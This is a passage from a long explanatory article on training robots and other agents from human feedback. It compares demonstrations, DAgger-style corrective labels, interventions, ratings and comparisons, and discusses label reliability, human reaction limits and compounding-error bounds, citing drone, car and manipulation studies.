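# The limits of human feedback in training agents

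## What does it mean to train an agent on human feedback?

Human feedback is information that people supply about how a system should behave, or how well it has behaved, and that a learning algorithm uses to change the system. An agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions in an environment, such as a robot arm, a drone or a program that operates a computer. Engineers train agents on human feedback because the main alternative, reinforcement learning from a programmed reward, requires a formula that scores the agent's behaviour, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A formula for either would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and one that is only roughly right tends to produce behaviour that scores well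 but leaves the table dirty. A person can instead show the robot how to clean the table, or look at the table afterwards and judge the result.

Training agents on human feedback goes back at least to the late 1980s, when the neural network ALVINN learned to steer a road vehicle by copying a human driver, and the practice now extends to household robots and language models. Some kinds of feedback are much harder for people to give than others. For example, a person needs skill and quick hands to steer a drone past a tree, but not to report afterwards whether it hit the tree. How much training can rely on human feedback depends largely on which kinds people can give well.

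### A drone and a tree

In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) flew a small quadrotor among real trees, with a human pilot as its teacher. The drone had a single camera on its nose and flew forward at a fixed speed and height, so the only thing left to control was how fast it moved left or right.

Each sideways velocity that the computer sends to the drone is an action. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. The drone's policy turns the current camera image into a velocity. A policy is usually a neural network, but Ross and colleagues used a weighted sum of image features. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, with every image and command from the start until the drone lands or hits something. The computer sent about ten commands a second, so a minute of flight contains about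 600 actions. Sideways velocity is a continuous action because it can take any value within a range. A drone that could only go left, right or straight would have discrete actions, as does a program that presses keys.

### What people can supply

In a demonstration, a person flies the drone with a joystick, steering around trees while watching the camera stream and seeing at once what each movement of the stick does. Every image, paired with the pilot's command, becomes a training example, and behaviour cloning fits the policy to predict the command from the image. Good pilots avoid trees early, so the data hardly ever contain a tree dead ahead and close. A policy with small flaws will sooner or later bring the drone there, and it then has no example to follow. This problem, called compounding error, occurs when small mistakes carry an agent into situations that its training data did not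 cover, where it makes larger ones. Demonstrations also require someone who can do the task by hand, and *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting feedback, warns that this may not be feasible in continuous control.

Corrective labels fill the gap in the data. Ross and colleagues used an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in which the drone flies under its own policy while a pilot watches and moves the joystick to show how it should fly. The computer records these movements but does not use them to steer the drone. The engineers then add these labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy and fly again. This way, the pilot labels the situations that the policy gets into. The drawback is that pilots must move the joystick without any response from the drone, and they found it easier to give the direction of a turn than its size.

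A person can also give feedback by intervening, which means taking control from the agent. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a car. The person watches the policy drive, takes over when it enters a dangerous situation, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only the person's actions during the takeover are added to the training data, as examples for the policy to copy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes work that also treats the intervention itself as evidence that the behaviour just before it was bad. Kelly and colleagues used the takeovers to estimate when the policy was in danger. Their policy was an ensemble of networks, so they logged how much the networks disagreed at each takeover and used the log to set a threshold above which disagreement signals danger.

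To give a rating, a person watches one action or a whole flight and scores it, say from 1 to 10, without having to steer. The score usually reaches the policy through a reward model, a network that learns to predict human judgments and whose output serves as the reward. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used simulated scores and trained their reward model to minimise the squared difference between the score and the sum of the predicted rewards along the trajectory. They also trained a reward model on demonstrations, teaching it to prefer the demonstration to random behaviour. Methods differ in how they interpret a score. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two earlier methods, TAMER, which treats the score as a measure of how good the action is in the long run, and COACH, which treats it as a measure of how much better the action is than what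 the agent usually does. Under COACH's interpretation, people should stop praising a clumsy swerve as the drone improves.

In a comparison, the person sees two attempts and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and let them choose either clip, call the two equal or decline to compare them. A reward model then learns to predict the choices, using a formula that converts the difference between the clips' predicted rewards into the probability that the person picks one over the other.

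The crudest form of human feedback is a verdict on the outcome, such as whether the drone got past the tree. A flight can involve 600 separate actions, and the verdict doesn't show which of them helped. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem for robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and the software converts the mark into rewards of −1 for every step, except the last, which gets 0 after a success and a large penalty after a failure. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining. An action's advantage is the reward collected over the next few steps, plus the value predicted after them, minus the value predicted before. The advantage is zero if the action brings success nearer by exactly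 the time it took, negative for a fumble and positive for a shortcut. Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold are tagged "positive" and the rest "negative". The policy trains on all of them with the tag as an extra input, and engineers set the tag to "positive" when the robot is in use.

Working systems combine these forms of feedback. Amin and colleagues started from demonstrations and added verdicts and interventions. They tagged every action from an intervention as positive, assuming that experts correct well, though they note that taking over is disruptive and that even experts cannot guarantee interventions of consistent quality. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes a similar arrangement in which sixteen two-armed robots send their own attempts, human corrections and success-or-failure labels to one shared store of training data.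 It recommends training on rewards when outcomes are easier to judge than actions are to label.

### What "discrete" describes

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating all feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, there are two options and the person sees both. In a demonstration, the options are all the flights the pilot could have flown, which nobody lists. A person who presses an off switch has chosen to stop the drone over letting it continue. The model assumes that the probability of picking an option rises exponentially with its reward, and a single parameter sets how closely people's choices follow the reward. Researchers still build on this model, for instance in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026). Jeon and colleagues point out that engineers have to guess the options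 when nobody has listed them. If the joystick cannot command a hard turn but the engineers include hard turns among the options, the algorithm will infer from the pilot's flying that the pilot prefers gentle turns.

"Discrete" can describe the agent's actions (a key press rather than a velocity), the person's answer (a yes or no rather than a stick position) or the timing of that answer (once per flight rather than continuously), and these are easy to confuse. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies the answer and its timing separately. The distinction matters because each of the three can be discrete or continuous regardless of the others. For example, the robots of Amin and colleagues receive joint positions 50 times a second, which is nearly continuous control, but the verdict on each attempt is a yes or no. An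 attempt at an espresso may last 200 seconds, so one answer can cover 10,000 commands. The answer to a comparison can also be continuous. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaced the usual answers of left, right or equal with a scale on which people marked how much better one clip was.

Schemes also differ in who chooses when the person steps in. In the scheme of Kelly and colleagues, the person chooses. In "robot-gated" schemes, the software determines when to call for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a function to predict when a person would have stepped in, so that the calls become rarer as the agent improves. The choice affects both the person's workload and the data, and *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies the timing of the takeover as a key factor in the quality of the expert's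 data. Where people give feedback only when they like, silence is ambiguous because it may mean that they approve or that they were looking at something else.

### What makes a label reliable

A labeller is any person whose demonstrations, corrections or judgments are used in training. Suppose two labellers watch recorded flights and mark each one as a success or a failure. We can check whether each labeller gives the same flight the same mark a week later, whether the two labellers agree with each other, and whether their marks are correct. Labellers who always answer a yes-or-no question correctly will also be consistent and agree with each other, but labellers who are consistent and agree can still be wrong. For example, if a camera to the left of a drone doesn't show it clipping a branch on its right, both labellers might wrongly mark the flight as a success, and do so again a week later.

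Metz, Lindner and colleagues make the same distinction between precision and bias. They note that researchers can measure precision by asking the same question again, but need reference cases with known answers to measure bias. Those cases are scarce in the tasks for which people turned to human feedback. For some questions, such as whether a flight was graceful, there may be no right answer.

Even agreement needs care, because labellers who mostly give the same answer will often coincide by luck. Suppose the two labellers agree on 90% of flights and each marks 85% as successes. Their answers must then fall out like this:

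| | Second labeller: success | Second labeller: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller: success | 80% | 5% | 85% |
| First labeller: failure | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Total | 85% | 15% | 100% |

Had both ignored the recordings and answered "success" at random 85% of the time, they would have agreed on a success in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of cases and on a failure in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, which makes 74.5% by chance alone. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room the labellers filled:

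kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The labellers agree 90% of the time, but kappa is only 0.61 because when the first labeller reports a failure, the second agrees only two times in three. Failures may be the cases the engineers most want to find.

Kappa doesn't measure whether two raters are correct. Exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so disagreeing on 10% of cases means their average error rate is at least 5%. Their agreement on the other 90% sets no useful upper limit on that rate, because they could both be wrong on any share of those cases.

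The kind of mistake people make therefore matters. Random errors, such as slips of the finger, are independent from one label to the next. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however clear the difference between the clips. Half of those random answers will be right by chance, so this implies a 5% error rate even on the easiest pairs. Collecting more labels for each comparison and taking the majority answer reduces this kind of error. If each labeller errs independently on 10% of flights, a majority of three errs on 2.8% and a majority of five on 0.9%.

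A shared error is one that most people make in the same circumstances. Suppose the camera lens makes near misses look safely distant, so everybody misjudges the same 10% of flights. A majority vote of five hundred labellers will misjudge them too. If the labellers make no other mistakes, they will agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1. Training can then make the damage worse.

Labellers may also not know what happened, even if they do nothing wrong with the information they have. The pilot who taught the drone could not tell some branches from the background, and Ross and colleagues give this as one reason the drone handled branches badly. The effect on the training data depends on the form that the labeller fills in. Christiano and colleagues discarded every pair that a person declined to compare, so they lost only one label each time someone could not tell. If the form requires an answer,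 the labels will contain random errors if people guess, or shared errors if everyone assumes that no visible collision means success. Adding another labeller who sees the same footage will not help, but adding a second camera might.

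## How precisely can people demonstrate or correct an action?

Even when labellers can see everything that matters, the accuracy of feedback they give by moving a joystick or similar control depends on how quickly they react, how precisely they move their hand and whether the agent responds to the movement. People demonstrate movements fairly well when they control the agent and watch it respond, but they do worse when the agent follows its own policy and they have to indicate how sharply it should have turned.

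### Reaction, choice and aim

People need time to react, and more time if they have more options. In the early 1950s the British psychologist William Hick sat people in front of up to ten lamps and had them press the matching key whenever one lit up. Their average reaction time followed what psychologists now call Hick's law:

T = b × log₂(n + 1)

Here n is the number of equally likely lamps and b is a constant that the experimenter measures. The logarithm to base 2 gives the size of the choice in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The added 1 allows for not knowing whether any lamp will light. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviewed such experiments and put the rate at about 5 bits per second, which makes b about 0.2 seconds. The formula then gives 0.3 seconds for two lamps and 0.7 seconds for ten.

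An agent keeps moving while its teacher reacts. Ross and colleagues flew their drone at about 1.5 metres per second through dense forest, with roughly one tree in every three-by-three-metre patch. If the pilot took 0.3 seconds to react, the drone would cover 45 centimetres and receive three commands before the pilot responded. If it suddenly swung towards a tree, the pilot's next three labels would still be based on the view from before the swing.

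Aiming takes time too. Fitts's law, named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, gives the time a person needs to move a hand or a pointer to a target of width W at a distance D:

T = a + b × log₂(2D / W)

The constants a and b depend on the person and the device. The logarithm measures the difficulty of the movement in bits, and halving the width of the target adds one bit. Zheng and Meister report that Fitts's practised subjects reached 10 to 12 bits per second in short bursts. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 4.78 to 6.37 bits per second for people using an ordinary computer mouse. Doubling the precision therefore adds about a tenth of a second to the movement at best, and about two tenths with a mouse.

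These rates help explain why the size of a turn is harder to give than its direction. The direction takes one bit, while a steering value with 256 levels takes up to eight, or roughly 0.7 to 1.7 seconds for one careful setting. People steer cars and drones without such delays because they make a rough movement, watch what happens and adjust it, rather than setting each value from scratch.

### Why a robot's command rate overstates the task

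People teach robot arms to fold laundry, even though demonstrators seem to supply information much more slowly than the arms receive it. An arm with seven joints, commanded 50 times a second like the laundry-folding robots of Amin and colleagues, receives 7 × 50 × 8 = 2,800 bits per second if each joint position is encoded in 8 bits. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, and by that count the arm needs 280 times as much information as its demonstrator can supply.

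The 2,800 is an upper bound, because it assumes that every joint is equally likely to go to any of its 256 positions at every step. Zheng and Meister point out the same mistake in counting keystrokes. A fast typist hits ten keys a second, and a naive count would take the logarithm of the number of keys on the keyboard. But English is so predictable that each character contributes only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. If typists have to copy random characters, they slow down sharply. The general formula is

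information = H(A) − H(A | C)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do in the next second, and H(A | C) is the uncertainty that remains when we know the task and everything that led up to that second. The second term removes noise, such as whether a keystroke lasted 91 or 92 milliseconds.

An arm's motion is predictable too, because the arm barely moves in a fiftieth of a second and most of each command follows from the last few. If a joint's next position always lies within two levels of where steady motion would put it, there are five possibilities instead of 256. Specifying one of five takes about 2.3 bits, which reduces the total for the arm from 2,800 to about 810 bits per second. The joints also move together. A hand's position and orientation have only six dimensions, so a person who steers the hand has fewer things to control than the arm has joints. Much of the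 remaining variation doesn't matter, because a robot can pick up a towel a few millimetres from where the demonstrator did, although threading a needle would require more precision.

The figure of 10 bits per second is also only a rough guide. The activities in Zheng and Meister's review range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, and they describe many of these numbers as rough estimates. They also count only the differences that matter to the task, which leaves out most of what the muscles do. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, uses a Rubik's cube to explain how a slow stream of choices can produce fast and detailed movement. A skilled solver decides a few times a second which face to turn. Practised coordination, touch and sight then control the grip, finger positions and small corrections, and the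 mechanics of the cube help. Similarly, someone demonstrating how to fold a towel chooses a corner to grasp, but the recording also captures a lot of skilled movement that the person never consciously chose.

If Jiang is right, a person who gives labels without controlling the agent should lose much of this skill, since fine corrections depend on seeing and feeling the result. The drone is a good test because pilots set only its velocity, a single number that at 8 bits per command came to 80 bits per second, before any allowance for smooth steering. Pilots could fly the drone well but had trouble labeling the same number when it ignored the joystick, so the amount of information can't have been the main obstacle.

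### Differences between demonstrators

Even people with full control demonstrate imperfectly, and a policy copies their faults along with their skill. In the dense forest, Ross and colleagues' pilot flew about 500 metres and hit only one tree trunk. Counting thin branches and leaves, the pilot averaged only about 80 metres between failures, so even a perfect copy would have failed about as often. The trained drone averaged about 40 metres.

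In *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) trained robots on manipulation tasks by behaviour cloning. The results varied widely, and more demonstrations did not always improve them. They attributed this to imperfections in the human demonstrations.

Some of the variation in demonstrations has little to do with skill. Suppose a demonstrator stops for two seconds to decide which cup to pick up. At 50 commands a second, the recording gains 100 examples in which the demonstrated action is to stay still. A policy that sees only the current image may learn to stop at that point, and because the image then doesn't change, it may never start again. Demonstrators also choose different strategies. One pilot may correctly pass a tree on the left and another on the right, but a policy that minimises the squared difference from their commands can steer between the two paths and hit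 the tree.

### DAgger with a human pilot

Even skilled and consistent demonstrators rarely get into the situations that a learner's own mistakes lead to. DAgger collects data on these situations over several rounds. To train a drone, for example, engineers let it fly under its latest policy in each round. A human pilot labels the situations it reaches with the actions they would take, and the computer fits a new policy to all the data so far. Each policy therefore learns from both ordinary flight and near misses. After several rounds, the engineers keep the policy that best matches the pilot's choices in the situations that policy reaches.

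Ross and colleagues first tried this indoors with plastic trees in eleven arrangements. In one arrangement they show in detail, the drone failed to get past the obstacles after each of the first two rounds of training and succeeded after the third. By then, the pilot did not have to intervene in any of the eleven. Outdoors, the drone sometimes hit large trees in plain view after the first round, but rarely later.

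The pilots had trouble judging the size of a turn and often turned too far. Ross and colleagues warn that performance can degrade quickly once the policy starts to copy these excessive turns. A pilot in control pushes the stick, sees the view swing round and eases off. If the drone ignores the stick, a tree ahead stays in the middle of the picture, and the pilot gets no sign that the turn is already sharp enough.

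Even the correct direction can be hard to judge from the image alone. On one flight, the drone passed a tree on the left, although passing on the right looked more natural. It was still drifting left from its previous turn, so swerving right would have been harder. A pilot who judged only by the image might have labelled this correct decision a mistake.

Ross and colleagues tried two remedies. To replace some of the missing response, they drew a vertical line on the camera image that moved left or right with the joystick and showed roughly where the drone would go under that command. To deal with slow reactions, they let the pilot label a recording played at a third of its real speed, so that a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds corresponded to only 0.1 seconds of flight, or one image instead of three. Faster flight requires slower replay, so the labelling takes longer. They report that the line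 improved the labels and that slow replay allowed more accurate commands, but they give no figures for either.

The pilot could also take over or force a landing to avoid a crash. This protected the drone, but as a result the training data contained few of the moments just before a collision, when a good label would have been most useful.

People differ in the mistakes they make when correcting an action. In Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay's *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021), 34 people watched recordings of a simulated car driving among blocks towards an orange ball. They turned a steering wheel to show what the car should have done, but their steering did not affect the car. A path planner computed the best route from every point, so each steering label could be compared with a correct one. Some people turned too far or not far enough,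 and some turned too early or too late.

Schrum and colleagues trained a network to learn each person's habits and adjust the labels accordingly. On a drive they had held back from training, this brought the labels 63% closer to the planner's answers. The errors therefore weren't purely random, since random errors have no pattern to learn. The habits also differed from person to person, so averaging over several people might cancel some of the excess turn, but asking the same person again would repeat it.

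The correction requires engineers to have the right answers for some drives before they can learn anyone's habits. Those answers assume a single best route, so a person who sensibly preferred to pass a block on the other side would count as making an error. Schrum and colleagues also left training a car on the labels to a later study.

### Ten people and a pushing robot

The problems with the pilots' labels raise the question of whether people should label a learner's attempts or give more demonstrations instead. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested this with ten Berkeley students who knew robotics but not the algorithms. Their robot had to push one of four objects on a table until its centre was at least 10 centimetres from the centres of the others. At each step, a neural network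 used an overhead image to choose how far to rotate the robot's base (up to 1.5 degrees) and how far to extend or retract its arm (up to a centimetre), so each label consisted of two continuous numbers.

The students first watched a trained robot do the task and practised both ways of teaching. Each then gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. After that, they gave 40 more demonstrations and retroactively labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts, with the order balanced across the group. To label an attempt, they watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to indicate how the robot should have moved. The attempts came in two rounds of 20, as in DAgger. For each student, Laskey and colleagues compared a policy trained on 60 demonstrations with one trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 labelled attempts. They tested each policy on 30 new arrangements of the objects.

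The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained with retroactive labels. The latter also predicted their own teachers' labels less accurately. On held-out trajectories, their average error in arm extension was 3.4 millimetres, compared with 2.1 for the policies trained on demonstrations, and their error in rotation was 0.014 radians, compared with 0.009.

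One possible explanation is that the labels were inaccurate. Another is that the robot's mistakes took it into situations that were harder to learn from. Demonstrators mostly pushed forwards and sideways, whereas a robot that had gone off course needed to back up or change direction quickly. To examine the first explanation, Laskey and colleagues had five of the ten students give five more demonstrations each, then watch them and try to reproduce their own movements in the labelling interface. The correlation between the original and reproduced movements was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for arm extension, which means that a straight-line fit of one to the other would explain 36% of the variation in rotation but only 5% in extension.

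This is strong evidence that retroactive labels can differ greatly from what the same person does when in control. The students had help much like that of the drone pilots, with the video running at half speed and an overlay showing the size of the movement they had entered. Such aids evidently do not always restore the precision that people lose when the agent stops responding.

The comparison of success rates is less certain, and Laskey and colleagues call it a pilot study. Each method had about 300 test attempts in total, but these came from only ten teachers, all robotics students, on one task with one robot. The correlations are based on half of those teachers. The labelled attempts also differed from the demonstrations in both label quality and the difficulty of the situations, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 20-point gap.

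Laskey and colleagues also ran simulations in which a program computed the correct labels. An agent had to cross a 15 by 15 grid, and at each step it could move in one of four directions or stay put. DAgger did better than demonstrations when the policy was a simple linear classifier, but the two did equally well when it was a large decision tree that could represent the teacher's behaviour exactly. When each label had a 30% chance of being random, both methods needed more data but still reached the teacher's level. A consistent error, such as a habit of turning too far, would not average out in the way these random ones did.

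They also proved that DAgger can fail even with a teacher that never mislabels. In their example, an agent chooses left or right three times, but its policy can only be "always left" or "always right". "Always left" is the better policy. The teacher's first move is left, but with probability 1/4 a random slip takes the agent to the right-hand side, where the two remaining correct moves are both right. A demonstration therefore contains either three lefts or one left and two rights. If more than three quarters of the initial demonstrations happen to contain a slip, rights outnumber lefts and the first policy is "always right". From then on, the agent always goes to the right-hand side and the teacher labels two of its three moves "right", so the policy never changes.

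The chance of this falls exponentially with the number of initial demonstrations, and with 20 it is less than one in a million. The example is more useful as a warning about policies too simple to learn both the task and the recoveries. If such a policy starts badly, correct labels can reinforce the bad start, because they give the best action in a situation the agent should have avoided.

### Accurate labels from a computed teacher

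If inaccurate labels are a large part of the problem, DAgger should do well when a program supplies the labels. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) offers a test of this. A robot pushes objects around a crowded surface until its gripper can reach a target, and its arm often blocks the camera. At each step, the robot picks one of sixteen short movements. The teacher is a network that sees every object all the time and succeeds in 96.7% of simulated scenes. The learner gets the teacher's predicted course of events at the start, but after that it sees only the objects that the arm does not hide.

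Boyalakuntla and colleagues varied where the labels came from while keeping their number equal. One learner trained on situations that the teacher reached while doing the task itself. Another trained on situations that the learner reached, with the teacher stating what it would have done there. They tested the results on 511 new simulated scenes and averaged over three training runs:

| Source of the situations | 26,373 labels | 111,555 labels |
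|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own attempts | 66.7% | 78.8% |
| Learner's attempts | 87.8% | 90.7% |

The larger set in the bottom row also includes the 26,373 labels from the teacher's attempts, because DAgger keeps all earlier data. With the number of labels held equal, labeling the learner's situations instead of the teacher's raised success by 21.1 percentage points. Collecting four times as many labels from the teacher's attempts raised it by only 12.1 points. Most of DAgger's gain came in the first round, which brought success to 87.1%.

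A learner's mistakes can therefore be excellent situations to label, provided that the labels are good. This weakens, but does not rule out, one interpretation of Laskey and colleagues' experiment, that the situations themselves caused the problem. The two studies differ in more than label accuracy. The computed teacher has no reaction delay and has information about objects that a person watching a video would miss. It chooses from sixteen movements, whereas the students had to set two continuous values. It also gives a probability for each movement, which provides more information than a single answer. It labelled attempts in 2,097 training scenes, far more than a student could label in two hours.

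The result also differs from Laskey and colleagues' simulations, where DAgger lost its advantage once the policy was flexible enough. This is probably because their grid world moved the agent to a wrong square 16% of the time, even when the teacher was controlling it, so the demonstrations already contained many recoveries. In a crowded scene, one different push changes which objects touch and what the next push will do, so a learner soon reaches arrangements that the teacher's demonstrations don't include.

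### Giving the person full control

A person can also correct a learner's mistakes by taking over the controls, which lets them see how the system responds to their actions, as they can't when they only provide labels. Kelly and colleagues used this approach in HG-DAgger, which they tested on a car. Citing Laskey and colleagues' findings, they argue that people give better labels during uninterrupted stretches of control.

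Their argument also applies to a compromise in the original DAgger, where the software chooses at random, at every step, whether to carry out the teacher's action or the learner's. The odds favour the teacher early in training and then shift towards the learner. To a driver, a car that follows only some of their commands feels as if its steering lags. Kelly and colleagues note that people who sense they have less control often respond more strongly, which can lead to overcorrection.

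Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behaviour cloning on a two-lane road with parked cars about 30 metres apart. All three policies started from the same 10,000 human labels, and each then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger's performance became unstable in the later rounds, when the software carried out fewer of the driver's actions. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag in the car's response made the driver's labels less accurate, though they did not measure label quality directly.

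Kelly and colleagues then tested the policies in a real car with simulated obstacles. Over the first 5,000 recorded steps of each test, the policy trained by behaviour cloning collided once and left the road six times, DAgger's did each once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The HG-DAgger policy's steering angles were also distributed more like a human driver's. With so few events, the difference between one collision and none could easily be luck, and Kelly and colleagues treat the road test only as a reason for further trials. The simulations offer better support for full control.

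The person must watch constantly, notice that the car is heading for trouble, decide to act and bring it back before it crashes. During a half-second delay, the car travels 2.5 metres at 5 metres per second, or 15 metres at a motorway speed of 30 metres per second. Kelly and colleagues therefore say that the method is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly recognise danger and react. As the policy improves, failures become rarer, but the person still has to watch for them. Ablett and colleagues add that the number of corrections the policy will need can't be known in advance, so the work may be exhausting.

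Software can do part of the work of watching the robot for failures. Kelly and colleagues used their threshold on the networks' disagreement to divide possible starting points into safe and unsafe ones. In simulation, the finished policy had about one-twelfth as many collisions per metre when it started from the safe points as from the unsafe ones. They did not use this measure to alert the driver during training. Ablett and colleagues did build an alarm, called FIRE, which uses a network trained to tell the expert's actions from the policy's. If several actions in a row look unlike the expert's, the robot stops and asks the person whether it was about to fail. If the person says yes, they take over and move the robot to a position from which they expect it to succeed. If they say no, the system requires a longer run of suspicious actions before it stops again. If the alarm misses a failure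 and the person has to stop the robot, the system requires a shorter run.

On several manipulation tasks, policies trained this way did much better than behaviour cloning with the same amount of expert data. The person still has to catch the failures the alarm misses, but when the alarm goes off, the robot waits for their answer, which can give them time to think. This requires a robot that can stop safely at any moment, such as an arm pushing objects slowly across a table, and so rules out a car in fast traffic.

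## Why are discrete choices easier to learn from than continuous control?

Discrete choices are easier to learn from partly because people can say which way to turn more reliably than how far. Continuous actions are also harder for a policy to copy. Even if the demonstrator never makes a mistake, the policy can blend two good actions into a bad one, and its small copying errors can grow as an attempt goes on.

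### Averaging two good answers

Suppose a drone is heading straight for a tree, and its training data come from many skilled pilots. Half of them pass the tree on the left, with a sideways velocity of −1, and half pass it on the right, with +1. Behaviour cloning with squared error looks for the single velocity a that minimises the average squared difference from the pilots' commands:

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

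Squared error is lowest when the policy predicts the mean of the demonstrated actions. Here the mean is a = 0, a command no pilot gave, so the drone flies into the tree. More demonstrations or a larger network will not help, because the mean would still be 0.

A policy can instead be given two options, left and right, and trained to output a probability for each. The usual training objective is the log-loss, a penalty of log(1/p) when the policy gave probability p to the action the pilot took. If half the pilots went left and the policy gives "left" a probability of q, its average penalty is ½ log(1/q) + ½ log(1/(1 − q)), which is lowest at q = ½. The drone then picks a side at random and misses the tree. Once it has moved slightly left, the tree appears on the right of the image, and nearly every pilot would keep going left from there, so the drone's later choices tend to agree with its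 first.

A policy can do this without a list of options if it can represent two separate peaks of probability, as some continuous policies can. A diffusion policy starts from a random action and refines it over several steps until it resembles the demonstrated ones, so it can end up at −1 or +1 depending on where it started. Flow policies work in a similar way. Many roboticists have assumed that this is why such policies outperform regression, which predicts a single action by minimising squared error.

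In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 28 common benchmarks, using the same network architectures for flow and regression policies. The flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision, such as inserting one part into another. In one task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go round it on either side, but the actions sampled from the flow policy all went the same way. When the researchers replaced the flow policy's random action with the mean of 64 samples, success fell only from 97% to 95% in block pushing, from 99% to 97% in a kitchen task and from 80% to 76% in hanging up a tool. If the samples had split as the pilots did, averaging them should have reduced success far more.

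To remove disagreement between demonstrations, Pan and colleagues collected new ones from a trained flow policy with its randomness switched off. Flow policies trained on these still beat regression, by 72% to 64%. With the original human demonstrations the gap was wider, at 78% to 58%, so inconsistent demonstrators may account for some of the gap, although the two data sets could also differ in other ways. Engineers can construct tasks where averaging makes a policy fail, but averaging is not the main reason continuous actions are hard to copy on these benchmarks.

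### How small errors add up over an attempt

The other difficulty, compounding error, is simple to express mathematically when the actions are discrete. Suppose that at each step a policy chooses a different action from its teacher with probability e, measured in the situations that the teacher's attempts reach. An attempt lasts T steps, and the loss at each step is at most 1.

Until they first disagree, the policy and the teacher pass through the same situations. The probability that the first disagreement comes at any particular step is therefore at most e. After it, the policy may be somewhere that the demonstrations never covered, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 on every step that remains, which is at most T. Adding this up over the T steps at which the first disagreement could occur gives

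extra cost ≤ T × e × T = T²e

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 steps' worth of cost. If each mistake cost only the step on which it happened, the total would be T × e = 0.1. Counting just the steps that really remain after each mistake lowers the 10 to about 5, but the growth with T² stays, so an attempt twice as long can cost four times as much. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that costs can grow this fast even in an environment with only three states, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) recount in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

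The worst case requires mistakes that the agent can't undo. If the teacher could recover from any wrong action with a total added loss of at most μ, the bound for a policy trained with DAgger would be about μTe instead.

### Removing the dependence on length

Foster and colleagues found that behaviour cloning can avoid the T² growth in error without any corrective labels if it uses the log-loss. Their argument concerns whole attempts. The log-loss summed over an attempt is log(1/P), where P is the probability that the policy takes all of the teacher's actions in turn. Training therefore makes the teacher's complete attempts as probable as possible.

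Let q be the probability that the policy and a deterministic teacher disagree at least once during an attempt. If the total reward for an attempt is at most R, the policy loses at most R × q. The value of q is the same whether we follow the teacher's attempts or the policy's, because the two coincide until the first disagreement. We can therefore estimate q from demonstrations alone, even though they don't show what happens after a mistake. A candidate policy that often departs from the teacher somewhere in an attempt will soon do so in one of the demonstrations, and the log-loss will count heavily against it, however long the attempts are. With probability 1 − δ, this gives

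reward lost ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and N is the number of policies that training could have selected. T does not appear. Suppose a task simply succeeds or fails, so that R = 1, and training picks one of a million policies from 1,000 demonstrations. With 95% confidence, the policy's success rate is then at most 14 percentage points below the teacher's, whether an attempt takes 100 steps or 10,000.

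The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The teacher's own policy must be among the N candidates. Each candidate must use the same parameters at every step, as a single neural network does, because a separate set for each step would make log N grow with T. If the agent earns reward at every step, R grows with T, so the loss grows in proportion to T rather than T². The teacher must also be deterministic. For a teacher who acts partly at random, the loss falls with 1/√n instead of 1/n, and with a reward at every step the agent may need a number of demonstrations proportional to T². People rarely act the same way twice, so the slower rate is more realistic for human demonstrators.

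Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these assumptions, labelling the situations the learner reaches has no general advantage over demonstrations, which fits Laskey and colleagues' grid-world result. Foster and colleagues note that such labelling may still be worthwhile in practice, because real policies often cannot represent the teacher exactly.

### Why exact agreement fails for continuous actions

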